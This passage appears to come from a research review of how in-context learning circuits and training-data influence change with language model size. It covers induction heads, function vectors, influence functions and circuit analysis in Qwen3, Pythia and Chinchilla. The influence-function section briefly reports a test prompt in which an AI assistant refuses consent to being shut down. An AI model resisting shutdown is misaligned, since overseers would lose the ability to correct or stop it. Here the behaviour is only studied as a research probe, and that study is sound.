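where L is the head's score for a matching label, S is its score for the sink, c covers the rest of the prompt, and a label that doesn't match scores zero. To see how the gate works, take four labels of which two match, with L = 2, S = 4 and c = 0. The matching labels get 21% of the attention. If S falls by 3, they get 76%.

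The gate that lowers S starts with sixteen heads in the early layers of Qwen3-4B, which detect repeated labels. Later heads combine their outputs into one direction in the activations at the arrow. When Gao and Gao added that direction to the activations for prompts without a repeated label, the sink's score fell by 1.75 to 3.65 relative to the matching labels in three strong readers. A random direction of the same length had hardly any effect. The gate is probably useful because most text contains no demonstrations, and a model that always copied a label after an arrow would usually be wrong.

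Disabling the brakes in Qwen3-4B raised the margin by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, but the model then tended to give whichever label it had seen last. The brakes correct for the readers' bias towards recent labels.

To test the whole account, the experimenters kept only the heads they had identified (and the last few MLP blocks) at the final position and replaced the output of every other head there. With 189 of its 1,152 heads, Qwen3-4B did at least as well on invented labels as the intact model, while a random set of the same size failed. All other positions ran normally, so this tests how the model reads the table but not how it builds it. The other two models passed similar tests, with different heads in each role. The evidence for one step is weaker in those two models. Disabling the repeat detectors weakened the gate signal in all three models, but the answers changed as the account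 predicts only in Qwen3-4B.

### Separating the examples from the meaning

Flipped labels, unlike invented ones, have a meaning that the model must override to follow the demonstrations. Gao and Gao wrote each prompt once with natural labels, such as "animal" for sentences about animals and "food" for sentences about food, and once with the two words swapped. They always counted the answer that agreed with the demonstrations as correct, so a positive margin on a flipped prompt means that the model follows the demonstrations. In the 2023 experiment, following them counted as an error.

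Let R be the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations, and P the part that follows what the words mean. The margin is R + P with natural labels, where the two agree, and R − P with flipped labels, where they conflict. Half the sum of the two margins is therefore R, and half the difference is P.

In the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the margins were 2.18 and −0.03:

- R = (2.18 − 0.03)/2 = 1.07
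- P = (2.18 + 0.03)/2 = 1.10

In the 8-billion-parameter model, they were 6.74 and +1.05:

- R = (6.74 + 1.05)/2 = 3.90
- P = (6.74 − 1.05)/2 = 2.85

In the small model, the effects of the demonstrations and the word meanings almost exactly cancel. Both effects are stronger in the larger model, but the effect of the demonstrations has grown more. The resulting margin of 1.05 nats makes the flipped label nearly three times as likely as the natural one.

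This arithmetic could be done for any model, even one in which a single process produced both parts. The evidence that the parts are physically distinct comes from interventions. In Qwen3-4B, removing the MLP blocks outside the named ones caused a loss of 3.8 nats with natural labels but only 1.1 with invented symbols, which suggests that much of the effect of meaning comes from outside the lookup. The separation isn't complete, because the heads named from invented labels kept only a quarter to a half of R when the labels were ordinary words, and Gao and Gao had to add 110 heads in Qwen to recover the rest. Most of the added heads attended to the same places when the labels were invented, but had little effect on the answer in that case.

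### The same census at four sizes

To find out what changes with size, Gao and Gao disabled every head in the upper half of four Qwen3 base models, one at a time. In this census, a reader is any head whose removal lowers the margin, and a brake is any head whose removal raises it. They also counted the heads whose removal raises P, which are the brakes on word meaning. The results, in nats, were:

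| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, natural labels | 2.18 | 3.30 | 5.40 | 6.74 |
| Margin, flipped labels | −0.03 | +0.14 | +0.35 | +1.05 |
| R (demonstrations) | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 |
| P (word meaning) | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 |
| Readers: total effect (heads) | −2.08 (70) | −2.60 (48) | −4.69 (89) | −5.94 (103) |
| Brakes: total effect (heads) | +0.82 (13) | +1.21 (13) | +3.76 (56) | +3.27 (32) |
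| Brakes on word meaning: total effect on P (heads) | +1.73 (23) | +2.06 (24) | +3.61 (54) | +4.03 (74) |

From the smallest model to the largest, R grew 3.6-fold and P grew 2.6-fold. That difference is enough to turn a tie into a clear preference for the demonstrations without any new kind of component, so in the terms used earlier, the mechanism is reweighted. Someone who had studied only the 0.6-billion-parameter model would have found the right kinds of components but would have expected flipped labels to produce a tie in the 8-billion-parameter model too.

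The gate doesn't explain why larger models follow flipped labels more, because it works at every size but its effect doesn't grow steadily with model size. Adding its signal to prompts without a repeated label raised the margin by 1.75, 0.95, 0.25 and 1.11 nats from the smallest model to the largest, and removing it from prompts with repeated labels lowered the margin at every size.

Gao and Gao give the brakes on word meaning a larger role. They note that these brakes strengthen along with the flipped-label margin, and conclude that larger models have developed brakes that suppress the prior. The table supports this less well, because the readers also strengthen at every step, and with only four models many quantities will rise together. The prior also grows. The brakes remove 61%, 57%, 59% and 59% of the effect of meaning at the four sizes, measured against P plus what they suppress. Summed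 single-head effects are a crude measure, because heads can compensate for each other, but on these figures the brakes grow only about as fast as the prior. The faster growth of R is the simpler explanation. A stronger test would be to amplify the readers or the brakes in the smallest model and see whether it then follows flipped labels.

The claim that models of every size have the same parts also needs some care. Almost any network will contain some heads that help with a task and some that get in the way, so sorting heads by their effect will usually find both. The two smaller models have 288 heads in the layers tested, and about seven of them would count as brakes by chance even if none had any effect. The 13 found there are therefore weak evidence that these models have a whole population of brakes, although the strongest one is clearly real. In the two larger models, 640 heads were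 tested, which may account for some of the jump in the totals between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

The positions of the heads are better evidence of continuity. The 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models, which both have 28 layers, share their strongest brake (head 7 of layer 22) and nine reader positions. The two larger models, which both have 36 layers, share their five strongest readers and five strongest brakes. This is surprising because the numbering of heads is normally arbitrary. Gao and Gao can't tell whether the overlap comes from the models' starting values, the order of their training data or the task.

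Liu's prompts that labelled every animal "cat" provide separate evidence that models with a billion parameters have components that can override meaning. When Liu decoded the middle-layer activations of Llama-3.2-1B on descriptions of dogs, "dog" was ahead of "cat" almost every time, and it fell behind only in the upper layers. In Pythia-1B, replacing the attention outputs of three layers with those from a prompt with balanced labels removed almost all of the effect. The models are copying a repeated label here, not learning to swap labels, but the results show that a prompt can override a correct answer the model has already worked out.

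### Post-training and the 1-billion-parameter exception

Gao and Gao tested the same 189 heads from the Qwen3-4B base model in its instruction-tuned version, without searching again. The heads were still sufficient on invented labels, and they kept 79% of R on word labels. Tuning increased both parts of the margin to about two and a half times their size, R from 2.87 to 7.30 and P from 2.52 to 6.75, so the flipped-label margin (R − P) only rose from 0.35 to 0.55. The tuned model was far more confident with natural labels, but about as evenly split as before with flipped ones. Krishna Kumar found a similar near-tie in the outputs of the tuned Llama-3.1-8B.

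This doesn't explain why Flan-PaLM followed flipped labels less than PaLM did. Tuning would have to strengthen P more than R to produce that result. Gao and Gao predicted this for Qwen but did not find it. One tuned model isn't enough to show which pattern is more typical, and developers use very different tuning data.

OLMo-2 is harder to explain by a change in balance alone. Gao and Gao tested six training checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter model and five of the 7-billion one. Copying a repeated label appeared first, then withholding a label when none had repeated, and then picking the label by class. The larger model reached the last stage by 630 billion training tokens, but the smaller one never did, even after 4 trillion. Gao and Gao conclude that the smaller model never developed readers.

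If so, larger OLMo-2 models add a part that the smaller ones lack, whereas larger Qwen3 models reweight parts that the smaller ones already have. But this conclusion is based on outputs from 30 prompts per checkpoint, not on a search for reader heads. The prompts that measured the last stage also had no repeated labels, and the gate normally keeps the readers inactive when labels don't repeat. A model with weak readers and a closed gate might therefore fail in the same way as a model with no readers. In either case, having too few parameters can't be the whole reason, since Qwen3-0.6B is smaller and has working reader heads.

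In tiny models, the training data can determine whether a gate develops. Gao and Gao trained transformers from scratch on the labelling task, using the same architecture and 3.4 million parameters in every run. All six models trained on ordinary versions of the task developed label storage and readers, but none developed a gate, because looking up the label always helped. Gao and Gao then changed the data so that the lookup gave the wrong answer whenever no label had repeated. Four of five models learned this version, and all four developed a gate.

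### Where the account stops working

Gao and Gao wrote down their predictions before comparing models of different sizes, and several were wrong. They expected the overall strength of the brakes to rise with each increase in size, but it fell from 3.76 nats at 4 billion parameters to 3.27 at 8 billion. They expected the 1.7-billion-parameter model to favor word meaning on flipped prompts, but it slightly favored the flipped labels, by too small a margin to be conclusive. They also expected the gate signal to have a clear effect at its normal strength in every model, but the 4-billion-parameter model required double that strength. Their broader predictions, that R would grow faster than P and that the flipped-label margin would rise with size, were correct.

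The attention formula also fails on longer prompts. Fitted on prompts with twelve demonstrations, it predicted too much attention to matching labels in over 90% of heads when the prompt had eighteen. Each head seems to give matching labels a roughly fixed total, so extra demonstrations divide the same attention among more positions. One strong reader gave matching labels 18% of its attention when there were six of them and 19% when there were nine. The account therefore doesn't yet explain what happens inside a model given dozens of flipped examples, which some models need before they change their answers. It is also unclear what sets the strength of the brakes. Fine-tuning on prompts with many demonstrations was expected to strengthen them, but it made the model more dependent on its readers instead.

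The tasks were also narrow, with two classes, short sentences and mostly single-token labels. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, the same as the smallest PaLM model in the 2023 experiment; the largest PaLM model was nearly seventy times bigger. Yang and colleagues found separate heads for recognising the possible labels and for choosing between them in models of up to 34 billion parameters, so some such separation probably continues above 8 billion. Finding out whether R keeps outgrowing P in larger models, or some new part takes over, will require the same interventions on those models.

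## Do explanations found in small models still account for what larger models do?

The lookup circuit that Gao and Gao describe came from models with billions of parameters, but the best-known explanation of in-context learning, that induction heads produce most of it, came from attention-only transformers with a few layers. Olsson and colleagues proposed that this explanation might hold for models of any size. Later experiments support only part of that proposal, and model size is only one of the reasons.

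### Induction heads in models with a few layers

In their 2022 study, Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning without using tasks. They compared a model's average loss on the 500th token of a text with its average loss on the 50th. Loss on a token is the negative log of the probability the model gave that token, so a lower loss means a better prediction. A model that uses what it has read should predict the later token better. In models with more than one layer, the improvement settled at about 0.4 nats whatever the model's size, which means the model typically gave the right token about one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

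To find the source of this improvement, the group trained attention-only models with one to six layers and disabled their attention heads. Almost all the improvement came from induction heads. In another experiment, they changed the architecture so that each position's key also contained some of the preceding token's key. Induction heads then no longer depended on a head in an earlier layer, and one-layer models, which normally gain little from a longer text, also began to learn from context.

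The group had no such ablations for their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, so they relied on the resemblance between large and small models. At every size, induction heads formed at the same point in training as the improvement appeared. The group argued that if the mechanism changed with size, the change should have shown up in their measurements, and it did not. But they also warned against extrapolating over many orders of magnitude, and noted that larger models have room for combinations of heads that small ones do not.

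They also found heads in the 13-billion-parameter model that did more than copy. One test used lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At each colon, one head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same category. It also passed the standard test for copying random sequences. They therefore hypothesised that induction heads in large models match similar items as well as identical ones. This was plausible, but a few examples cannot establish how much of a large model's in-context learning depends on such heads.

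### Function vectors

Copying can't answer every prompt. If the demonstrations pair words with their opposites, the opposite of a new word usually appears nowhere in the prompt. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for heads that carry information about the task itself. They did this in three steps:

1. Run the model on many prompts that demonstrate a task, and save each head's average output at the last token.
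2. Shuffle the answers in the demonstrations so that they no longer show a task, and run the model again with one head's output replaced by its saved average.
3. Measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

In the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, the function vector for a task is the sum of the average outputs of the ten attention heads (out of 448) with the largest effect. Adding this vector to the activations at the last token of a prompt with no demonstrations raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the same procedure with 100 heads raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the models could answer with ten demonstrations. The vector for opposites also worked in the middle of ordinary sentences.

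This explanation also held in a model more than ten times larger. But the experiment shows only that the vector is enough to make a model perform a task, not whether the model needs these heads when its prompt contains demonstrations.

### Removing one kind of head at a time

Yin and Steinhardt tested this in 12 models: seven Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four GPT-2 models from 117 million to 1.6 billion, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They gave every attention head two scores.

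For the induction score, the model reads 50 random tokens, r₁ to r₅₀, followed by an exact copy, r′₁ to r′₅₀. If a(x → y) is the attention that the head pays from x to y, the score is

Σ a(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁), as a share of the head's total attention.

If the random sequence starts with "lamp, seven, blue", the sum includes the attention from the second "lamp" to the first "seven".

The function vector score is the measure from the second and third steps above. If p is a prompt with shuffled answers, y is the correct answer and ā is the head's average output on intact prompts, the score is

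P(y | p, with the head's output set to ā) − P(y | p).

They then took the top 2% of heads on each score. In seven of the 12 models the two groups shared no heads, and in the other five they overlapped by 5% to 15%. But the two scores were related. In most models, the function vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, and the induction heads ranked about as high on the function vector score.

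Removing the heads with high induction scores also removes some that carry function vectors, so a simple ablation is misleading. The researchers therefore ran each ablation in two versions. In the first, they chose which heads to remove purely by score. In the second, they removed induction heads but spared the top 2% of function vector heads, or removed function vector heads but spared the top 2% of induction heads. They removed between 1% and 20% of a model's heads, replacing each one's output with its average over the tasks, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations in each prompt.

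Removing the heads with the highest induction scores did more harm than removing random heads. In models above a billion parameters, that extra harm disappeared when the few heads that also had high function vector scores were kept. Removing function vector heads while keeping the induction heads still lowered accuracy considerably, and the gap between the two ablations widened as models grew. Earlier studies had probably attributed to induction heads in general an effect of the few heads that score highly on both measures.

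The evidence is weaker for the smallest models, where both kinds of head seemed to matter about equally. The 70-million-parameter Pythia has 48 heads, so its top 2% is a single head. Its function vector scores were also very low, and Yin and Steinhardt suggest that it may be too small to develop function vector heads at all. If so, larger models have a mechanism that the smallest one lacks, not just a different balance between the same two. But a low score doesn't prove that the mechanism is missing, because Llama 2 also had low scores and still lost more accuracy without its function vector heads than without its induction heads.

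Larger models depended more on function vector heads in the ablations, but the individual heads weren't stronger. Induction scores were similar at all sizes, and function vector scores showed no clear relation to size. The highest function vector scores were in Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B, whose heads are unusually wide for models of their size. The ablations and the scores may differ because a score for a single head misses work that many heads share. In the Qwen3 models that Gao and Gao compared, the strongest reader head accounted for 22% of the margin at 0.6 billion parameters and 15% at 8 billion.

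### Is the disagreement about size?

Yin and Steinhardt attribute the difference between their result and earlier work mainly to the choice of measure, and less to model size. When they repeated the ablations with the 2022 measure, which compares tokens 50 and 500, the result reversed. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models grew.

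The two measures capture different behaviours. Names and phrases often recur in ordinary text, so copying helps predict many of the tokens, whereas a prompt with ten demonstrations requires the model to perform a particular task. During training, the improvement in prediction between tokens 50 and 500 stayed flat once induction heads had formed, while the Pythia models' accuracy on tasks kept rising.

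Induction heads thus remain a reasonable explanation of the behaviour Olsson and colleagues proposed them for, at least in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The explanation fails for tasks taught by demonstrations, more clearly in larger models.

### One mechanism or two?

Yin and Steinhardt followed individual heads through eight checkpoints of each of the seven Pythia models to trace how induction heads turn into function vector heads. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function vector scores started to rise around step 16,000 and were still rising at the end of training. Early in training, many of the heads that became function vector heads had induction scores as high as those of dedicated induction heads, but these scores fell as their function vector scores rose.

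One explanation is that a head first learns to copy by induction, and training later replaces copying with something that works better. This doesn't account for the function vector heads that never had a high induction score. Alternatively, a function vector head might perform induction along with other tasks, so that its induction score falls as its attention spreads out. If so, function vector heads with low induction scores should matter little, but removing them does a lot of damage. Yin and Steinhardt favour neither explanation outright. They suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether function vector heads still develop.

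Both explanations depend on an induction score that measures only literal copying. The test uses random tokens, which don't belong to meaningful categories, so it can miss a head that matches by category. Gao and Gao describe their readers, which match sentences by class, as induction heads of this kind. Heads with high scores can even interfere with the readers. In Llama-3.2-3B, disabling the sixteen highest-scoring heads raised the margin by about a nat, because those heads had been keeping the readers' attention on the first position in the prompt.

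In the same circuit, the two Qwen3-4B heads that represent the class of the new sentence contain something like a function vector. Replacing these heads' outputs with those from a prompt whose last sentence belonged to the other class moved the margin 40% as far as changing the sentence itself did. Gao and Gao call this code the same kind of object as a function vector, although it represents the class of one sentence rather than a whole task. If they are right, the two mechanisms are successive steps of one lookup, in which one group of heads prepares the query and another compares it with the demonstrations. Asking which group drives in-context learning would then make little sense, because the model needs both.

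That can't fully explain tasks such as giving opposites or naming capital cities, where the model can't look up the answer in the prompt. All six tasks that Todd and colleagues feature are of this kind. Yin and Steinhardt took most of their tasks from the same collection, so their averages may favour function vector heads more than averages over a set of labelling tasks would.

The narrow claim that heads which copy exact tokens drive learning from demonstrations fails in models above a billion parameters. The broader claim, that heads which match similar items drive it, has support in labelling tasks for models of up to 8 billion parameters. But the broader claim is much harder to refute, because almost any head that attends to a relevant demonstration is matching on some kind of similarity.

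### Recognising the labels and choosing between them

Yang and colleagues offer a clue about what induction heads still contribute in larger models. They studied classification in six models of 3 to 34 billion parameters and scored each head by its direct effect on the label words. Each word in a model's vocabulary has an output vector, and the more the final activations point along that vector, the more likely the word becomes. The recognition score is the length of the part of a head's output that lies in the space spanned by the labels' vectors. A high score means that the head pushes the model towards answering with some label. The learning score measures how far that part favours the correct label over the others:

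learning score = (head's output) · (correct label's vector − wrong label's vector) / recognition score,

averaged over the wrong labels.

They then removed the top 3% of each kind of head from Llama3-8B, using eight-demonstration prompts from seven datasets. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were one of the labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Without the learning heads, the model still nearly always answered with one of the labels, but it chose the wrong one more often, and accuracy dropped by about 30%.

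When Yang and colleagues removed induction heads, the effect was much the same as removing recognition heads, including a large loss of accuracy. This is compatible with the finding that induction heads hardly matter above a billion parameters, because they did not spare overlapping heads, and their induction heads overlapped heavily with the recognition heads. Yin and Steinhardt also saw accuracy fall when they ablated induction heads without sparing the overlapping ones. Together, the results suggest that the induction heads that matter are those that also help to identify the possible answers.

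Which heads matter also depends on the task. When the experimenters replaced the label words with arbitrary tokens such as "0" and "1", removing the original recognition heads had little effect. In another test, they added the heads' saved outputs to prompts without demonstrations. Outputs from recognition heads restored accuracy on classification, while outputs from learning heads worked better when the model had to write a positive or negative film review. These experiments included no model below 3 billion parameters, so they can't show whether the smallest models divide the work the same way.

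### Which training documents shape an answer

A small-model explanation can also concern where an answer comes from. The model may be piecing together phrases from its training data, or drawing on documents that cover the same subject in different words. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, compared four models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The largest networks on which anyone had previously used influence functions were image models with 300 million parameters.

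An influence function estimates how much more likely an answer would become if the training data contained one more copy of a given document. Retraining the model for every document would be far too expensive, so the method uses directions in the space of parameters. Let d be the direction in which training on the document would move the parameters, and q the direction that most increases the log-probability of the answer. Then

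influence = q · H⁻¹d.

H is a matrix that describes how strongly the rest of the training data resists a change in each direction, and its inverse gives less weight to changes that meet strong resistance. Without H, the influence would only measure whether the two directions agree. An influence of 1 means that the extra copy would make the answer about 2.7 times as likely. H has a row and a column for every parameter, so the researchers approximated it layer by layer and considered only the MLP blocks. For most experiments, they scanned at least 10 million passages, only a fraction of the pretraining data.

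For most of the prompts they describe, the influential passages changed in character between the smallest model and the largest:

| Prompt and answer | 810 million parameters | 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| An AI assistant refuses consent to being shut down | A history of Anglican bishops in the American colonies; a report on an Israeli coalition that has "no right to continue existing" | A science-fiction scene in which a crew prepares to leave the computer Hal; a man close to death in a desert |
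| A sum about how many clips Natalia sold | A legal text about clips that secured an elevator | A calculation of the average number of friends in a group |
| Binary search code with meaningless variable names | Text that repeats A, B and C | A binary search written in Java |
| A mock account of Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister | A post about the band Nickelback, which the answer mentions | Satire about Brexit borders between Scottish villages |
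| "Inflation is often measured using" the Consumer Price Index | An explanation of the Consumer Price Index | Economics study notes that mention the Consumer Price Index |

On the shutdown prompt, the smallest model's 20 most influential passages all shared short strings of words with the prompt or answer but had little to do with its meaning. The largest model's most influential passages shared few words with the prompt, but were commonly about wanting to go on living or operating. The inflation prompt is an exception, because passages containing the answer were influential at both sizes, as was common for simple facts.

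The strongest evidence comes from translation, because shared words can't explain the result. For each model, the researchers took the ten most influential English passages for the shutdown prompt and the ten most influential for a factual prompt about water, then translated both prompts into Korean and Turkish. The English passages had almost no influence on the translated prompts in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size.

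Individual passages also seemed to have less influence on the larger model. In the five pairs of passages for which Grosse and colleagues give scores, the small model's score was about 2 to 27 times as high as the large model's. These pairs are only illustrations, and for some prompts the researchers skipped higher-ranked passages to show a more interesting one.

The explanation that a model recombines matching phrases would therefore fit the 810-million-parameter model on many of these prompts but miss most of what the method found at 52 billion. But the comparison has weaknesses. Many of the answers came from an AI assistant larger than any of the four models. A small model might assign such an answer a very low probability, and then almost the only passages that could raise that probability would be ones with the same words. The researchers also checked their approximation on language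 models only at 810 million parameters, so they did not establish that it was equally accurate at 52 billion. Finally, influence functions describe small changes around a finished model, and the researchers expected them to miss events such as the formation of a circuit. The results therefore don't show whether the large model computes its answers by a different mechanism.

### What later influence studies found

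Later work on factual questions agrees with the 2023 trend, with some qualifications. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) traced the answers of an 8-billion-parameter model through a training set of more than 160 billion tokens. It found that the passages with the most influence on an answer often did not state the relevant fact, and that ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that did. As models grew and trained on more text, the influential passages became more likely to state the fact. Even so, the match is incomplete in large models. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters in which documents supporting a fact reached the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

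*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), by contrast, concludes that training data influences models consistently across model sizes. This need not contradict the 2023 result, because a change in the whole training set could push small and large models in the same direction even if different documents mattered most for a particular answer.

A more basic problem is that the scores may not mean what they seem to. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that the method performed poorly in most of the settings they tried. They blame approximation errors, uncertain convergence during fine-tuning, and the definition of influence itself, since a change in a model's parameters need not produce a matching change in its behaviour. Sindlinger and colleagues also describe recent evidence that the standard method tends to find passages about general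 concepts in a prompt and miss the specific trait under study. This could explain some of the shared themes in the 52-billion-parameter model.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions directly by training pairs of GPT-2-type models in which only the first model's training data included a particular grammatical pattern or fact. Where only the first model had learned the pattern or fact, they knew which sentences had taught it and could check whether influence functions ranked those sentences highly. On average the top-ranked sentences were relevant, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact itself, and the results varied with the type of knowledge, the approximation and the scale of the model. The largest models in this test were of the GPT-2 medium type, which has about 345 million parameters, less than half as many as the smallest model in the 2023 study. The test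 therefore can't confirm the shift from shared phrases to shared themes.

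## Which circuits stay the same across model sizes?

Copying by induction heads explains less in larger models than it first seemed to, but other circuits have held up better. The most direct evidence comes from Tigges and colleagues, who followed the Pythia models through training on 300 billion tokens. They measured behaviour in models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters and looked for circuits in those of up to 2.8 billion. On the task they analysed most closely, the algorithm persisted even though the heads that carried it out changed.

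They chose four tasks that even small models can learn:

- naming the recipient (the indirect object) in the sentence about John giving Mary a drink
- choosing a pronoun, as in "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't", which should continue with "he"
- completing a range of years, as in "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any number above 32 is right
- making a verb agree with its subject, as in "The keys on the cabinet", which needs "are"

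To find each circuit, the researchers used gradients to estimate how much worse the model would do if each connection, taken separately, carried activations from an altered prompt. They then looked for the smallest set of high-scoring connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

### The same algorithm in different heads

In the Pythia models, the indirect-object circuit works in three steps:

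1. Induction heads, along with heads that detect duplicate tokens in the larger models, register that "John" has appeared twice.
2. Inhibition heads pass on which name is repeated and where it is.
3. At the end of the sentence, name-mover heads use this information to attend to "Mary" instead of "John", and copy it. Copy suppression heads separately lower the probability of "John".

In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion training tokens and stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model's performance did not fall. An explanation that named this head would have become wrong about a tenth of the way through training, but the description of the circuit's steps remained correct.

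To check whether a model still followed these steps, the researchers calculated for each one

share explained = (effect of disabling the heads identified for the step) / (effect of disabling every head that could influence it).

The shares were mostly above 50%, and above 70% for the name-mover and copy suppression heads. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they stayed fairly steady once the circuit had formed. The 70-million-parameter model never learned the task. The number of components in a circuit rose with model size on all four tasks, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9. In the larger models, more heads had the same function.

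This is good evidence that the algorithm stays the same across a seventeenfold increase in size, but where the share is 50%, half of a step's effect comes from heads that nobody has classified. The test for the first step is also fairly loose, since a head counted if its induction or duplicate-token score was above average and its attention pattern looked right. The researchers traced the algorithm through training only for the indirect-object task. For the other three tasks, they mainly tracked which components belonged to the circuit and how many there were.

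Different lists of heads are also weak evidence of different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, and the task varied only in how common the sequence's tokens were in the training data. The circuits differed even between repeated searches on tokens of similar frequency. But connections found for one frequency band also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuit's performance. The search method seems to pick one of many sets of connections that work equally well, so some of the differences between small and large models' circuits may come from the search.

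Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In the six models where direct ablations had confirmed that the two rules used different components, they found with their method that the circuits differed in both structure and function.

### Multiple choice in a 70-billion-parameter model

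Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, applied methods developed on small models to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They gave it multiple-choice exam questions with answers labelled A to D. They studied how the model finds the letter that matches the right answer, and left aside how it determines which answer is right.

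The methods worked at this size. Of the model's 5,200 attention heads and MLP blocks, 45 accounted for 80% of the total direct effect favouring the correct letter. When the researchers copied the outputs of those 45 components from one question into a run on another, the model mostly gave the letter that was correct for the first question. Attention patterns suggested that, in the last steps, "content gatherer" heads bring information from the text of the correct answer to the end of the prompt, and "correct letter" heads use it to find and copy the letter in front of that answer.

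It was harder to establish what information the correct letter heads use. The researchers reduced each head's queries and keys to three dimensions without loss of performance. Any four points fit in three dimensions, so this mainly shows that the heads need no information except which of the four labels they are reading. The researchers guessed that the dimensions encoded "Nth item in a list" and tested this by changing the prompts. Different punctuation made no real difference. With random capital letters such as O, E, B and P as labels, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly and the correct letter heads hardly contributed. "Nth item in a list" therefore explains only part of what the dimensions encode, and the rest seems to be specific to the letters A to D.

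These results show that the methods can transfer to a much larger model. They can't show whether a mechanism does, because the smaller Chinchilla models could not do the task:

| Chinchilla model | Accuracy when scored by letter | Accuracy when scored by answer text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model had some of the knowledge but could not use it to pick the right answer letter. It also failed when the question only asked which option matched a given word. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the smaller models failed because they had seen too few multiple-choice questions in training, not because the task was too hard for them.

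Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) found support for this in two later models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, they trained linear classifiers to identify the winning option from the activations at different points in the prompt. Right after the last option, the classifiers could already identify the winner's place in the list. When the researchers reassigned the letters without moving the answers, classifiers at that point could still identify the winner's place but not its letter, which became readable only near the end of the prompt. Both studies suggest that a model selects an answer and then looks up its label. But the correct letter heads in Chinchilla have no confirmed counterpart in the newer models, so the similarity between the two accounts doesn't establish that the models share a circuit.

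### Attention design and the factual-recall bottleneck

How a model's attention is built may affect the shape of a circuit more than size does. Qwen2.5's heads share keys and values in groups of six or seven, while Pythia's do not. Venkatesh, whose results on repeated sequences appeared earlier, also tested the indirect-object task and simple facts such as the capital of France. These are the numbers of heads that had to be disabled to do 80% of the possible damage:

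| Model | Indirect object | Facts the model knows | Facts known to all three models in the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two families differ clearly on every task, but the Pythia counts follow no steady trend with size. The count also depends heavily on which facts are used. For Pythia-6.9B, it was 4 on the 357 facts it knew and 93 on the 84 facts all three Pythia models knew. A measure that changes this much within one model is a poor basis for comparing sizes. The paper also reports two different counts for Qwen2.5-0.5B on factual recall, eight heads in the text and one in the table.

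Within Qwen2.5, however, disabling all the attention heads in the first layer did much more damage to factual recall in the larger models. It lowered accuracy on facts by 36% at 0.5 billion parameters, 97% at 1.5 billion and 93% at 7 billion. Venkatesh concludes that factual recall undergoes a phase transition between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and depends on a single bottleneck above that range.

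The ablations show that the larger models need the first layer, but they don't show that it recalls facts. On the indirect-object task, the most important head in both larger models was also in the first layer. Everything later in the model builds on that layer, so disabling it might damage almost any ability. Disabling heads elsewhere did little harm, so ablation isn't harmful in general, but this doesn't rule out general damage from losing the first layer. A better control would test whether the same ablation also ruins the prediction of ordinary text. If it does, the transition is a change in how the model processes its input, and the mechanism that retrieves facts may be the same at all three sizes.

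### Comparing two numbers

Within one model family, circuits for comparing numbers look much more stable. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, a student workshop paper, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) gave six models prompts such as "Is 1987 > 1923? Answer:". They then swapped the numbers and used activation patching to see which attention heads restored the original answer.

In Qwen2.5-3B, two heads in layer 24 restored 37% and 20% of the difference between the two answers, while the next best head restored only 7%. The activations for "yes" and "no" prompts overlapped before this layer and separated after it. Pushing either head's output along the direction that separated the "yes" and "no" activations often reversed the model's answer. A head in layer 20 fed both of the layer 24 heads.

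Qwen3-1.7B had a similar arrangement, with one head in layer 15 feeding two in layer 17. Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B each had a single leading head. In all four Qwen models, the signal appeared about 60% to 67% of the way through the layers. This is a clear case of relocation, although the models differ in generation as well as size.

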